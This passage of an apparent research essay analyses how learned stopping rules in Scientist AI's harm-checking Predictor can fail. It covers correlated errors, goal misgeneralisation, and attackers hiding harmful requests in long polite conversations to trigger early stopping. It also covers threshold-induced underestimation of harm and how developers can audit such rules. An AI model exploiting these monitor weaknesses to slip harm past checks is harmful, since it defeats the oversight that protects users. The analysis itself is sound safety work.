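(largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training) × (largest factor by which training raises that share).

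If the share is one in a million and training raises it at most a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The proof is simple given both numbers, but the paper acknowledges that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

One of its examples is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm. Serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong judgments about each, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the chance that a Predictor makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

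A stopping rule shows why errors might not be independent, since the same rule applies to every question. If one Predictor in 100 had a rule that ended its analysis too early on conversations of this kind, and that was enough to cause all 10,000 errors, the chance of them all occurring together would be one in 100. A penalty on tokens could make this worse by directly rewarding early stopping, even though nothing in training rewarded harm.

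### Learned rules can fail without having goals

Rejecting the argument for a utility-guided controller doesn't make learned budgeting safe. A learned rule has no objective to pursue at run time, but reward still shaped it, and it may behave badly on inputs unlike those in training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was usually at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The paper describes this as learning the wrong goal. The agent could equally have learned a fixed habit of moving towards the end, which would also make it miss the coin.

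A stopping rule could fail similarly. If long, polite conversations were almost always harmless in training, further analysis of them would rarely change the answer, and the rule might learn to stop early on them. An attacker could then hide a harmful request in such a conversation. The 2025 proposal relies on extra computation to defend against attacks and unfamiliar inputs, but a learned rule is least dependable in those cases.

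Stopping can also bias an answer when every step of the reasoning is honest. Suppose the Explainer is equally likely to produce two sets of statements about a possible harm. With one set, the Predictor gives the harm a probability of 0.02, and with the other 0.18. The right average is 0.10. Now add a confidence threshold that accepts any first estimate below 0.05 and otherwise averages in a second sample:

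| First estimate | Second estimate | Reported probability | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 25% |

The average report is 0.08, which understates the harm by a fifth. Taking a fixed number of samples, whether one or 20, would give an average of 0.10. Although no part of the system favors low estimates, the bias arises because they look confident and end the sampling, while high estimates lead to another sample.

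Fornasiere and colleagues argue that in Scientist AI, only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. They say the component that generates arguments can meet a lower standard, because the estimator will evaluate whatever it produces. But in the example, the estimator evaluates each set of statements correctly and the answer is still too low. Neutral evaluation of each argument isn't enough if something else determines how many arguments the system considers.

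### What developers can inspect

Developers can examine a budgeting policy most easily when a separate forecaster gives its predictions to a fixed rule outside the network. The 2026 design already uses this arrangement to decide whether to release an answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. A program then withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

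Suppose the threshold is 1 and the probability of harm without the answer is 1 percent. The program releases an answer that would raise the probability to 2 percent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.70, but withholds one that would raise it to 3 percent, because the log-odds rise by 1.12. Anyone can read this rule, change the threshold and check the forecasts against later events.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts this kind of agency. It distinguishes explicit agency, located in code that people can audit, from implicit agency hidden in the Predictor. A stopping rule like Re-FORC's would be explicit. Its forecaster could still make systematic errors, but developers could find them by letting some traces continue past the stopping point and comparing the results with the forecasts.

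A learned stopping head, such as OS-Pruner's, is harder to understand. Developers can record its probability of stopping at every step, but that number combines the expected gain from continuing with the penalty for using more tokens. If the head stops early, they can't tell from its output whether it predicted little improvement or had learned a high penalty.

The head is at least separate, so developers can remove it, along with any utility-guided controller it might contain. They can also set a minimum amount of reasoning or compare the head's decisions with those of a simpler rule.

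Developers lose that option when the model itself learns to stop, as in Settle and When2Think. Training it to stop changes the same weights that produce its reasoning, and the decision appears only as the probability of one token. Developers can still impose a cap, but they have no separate component to remove. Finding out whether the model compares values would require the kind of controlled probing and steering described earlier.

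*AI and World Models* (2026) objects more generally that Scientist AI's world model and inference engine are neural networks, so there is no tractable theory of either and no way to prove general results about them. The theorem from Bengio and colleagues partly answers this, since it covers the Predictors that training might produce without explaining how any of them works. But its two unknown quantities depend on what training puts inside the network, so researchers still need to examine the network's internals.

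The Explainer puts the system's reasoning about the question into statements that people can read. Those statements don't include a decision to stop after two samples, so a badly budgeted answer could still come with a readable explanation.

The design could support a more transparent arrangement. Bengio and colleagues let users query the Predictor about its own accuracy, for example how likely it is that the exact probability lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The data already determine the exact probability, so any uncertainty about the range comes from limited computation. An outside program could also query the Predictor for the probability that ten more samples would change the decision to release an answer, then weigh that probability against the computation the samples would require. These forecasts might be poor at first, but developers could test them by drawing the ten samples and checking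 whether the decision changed.
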